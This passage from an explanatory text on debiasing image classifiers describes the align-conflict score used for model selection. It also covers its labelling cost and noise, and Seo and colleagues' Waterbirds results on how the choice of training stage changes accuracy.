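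Anyone who selected a model by ordinary validation accuracy would wrongly reject the debiased network. In Nam and colleagues' experiment with 99.5% aligned images, the standard network would score 99.6% on a validation set drawn from the training data, and the debiased network would score about 62.5%.

Lee and colleagues propose the align-conflict score for this purpose. It is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on aligned and conflicting images:

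$$\text{AC score} = \frac{2\,A_{\text{aligned}}\,A_{\text{conflicting}}}{A_{\text{aligned}} + A_{\text{conflicting}}}$$

Both categories count equally, however rare the conflicting images are, and low accuracy in either one sharply lowers the score. A rule that uses only colour scores 0. In the comparison above, the standard network would score about 44% and the debiased one 63%, so the ranking reverses. The validation set can keep the training set's proportions, so researchers do not have to take extra conflicting images out of the training data to balance it.

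Someone must still mark each validation image as aligned or conflicting. This is much less work than labelling the whole training set, but both require knowing what the bias attribute is. The score can also be noisy. A validation set of 1,000 images with a conflict ratio of 1% has only ten conflicting images, so each one changes the accuracy on conflicting images by ten percentage points.

Seo and colleagues' results show how much the choice of training stage can matter. They trained Learning from Failure on fully aligned Waterbirds. When they chose the stage by accuracy on aligned validation images, the model reached 39.91% on conflicting images and 83.47% on aligned ones. When they chose the stage with the best accuracy on the conflicting test images, as they say some earlier work had done, it reached 71.58% and 63.64%. Someone whose data are all aligned can use only the first procedure,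 because a validation set drawn from such data has no conflicting images. The align-conflict score is undefined for the same reason.
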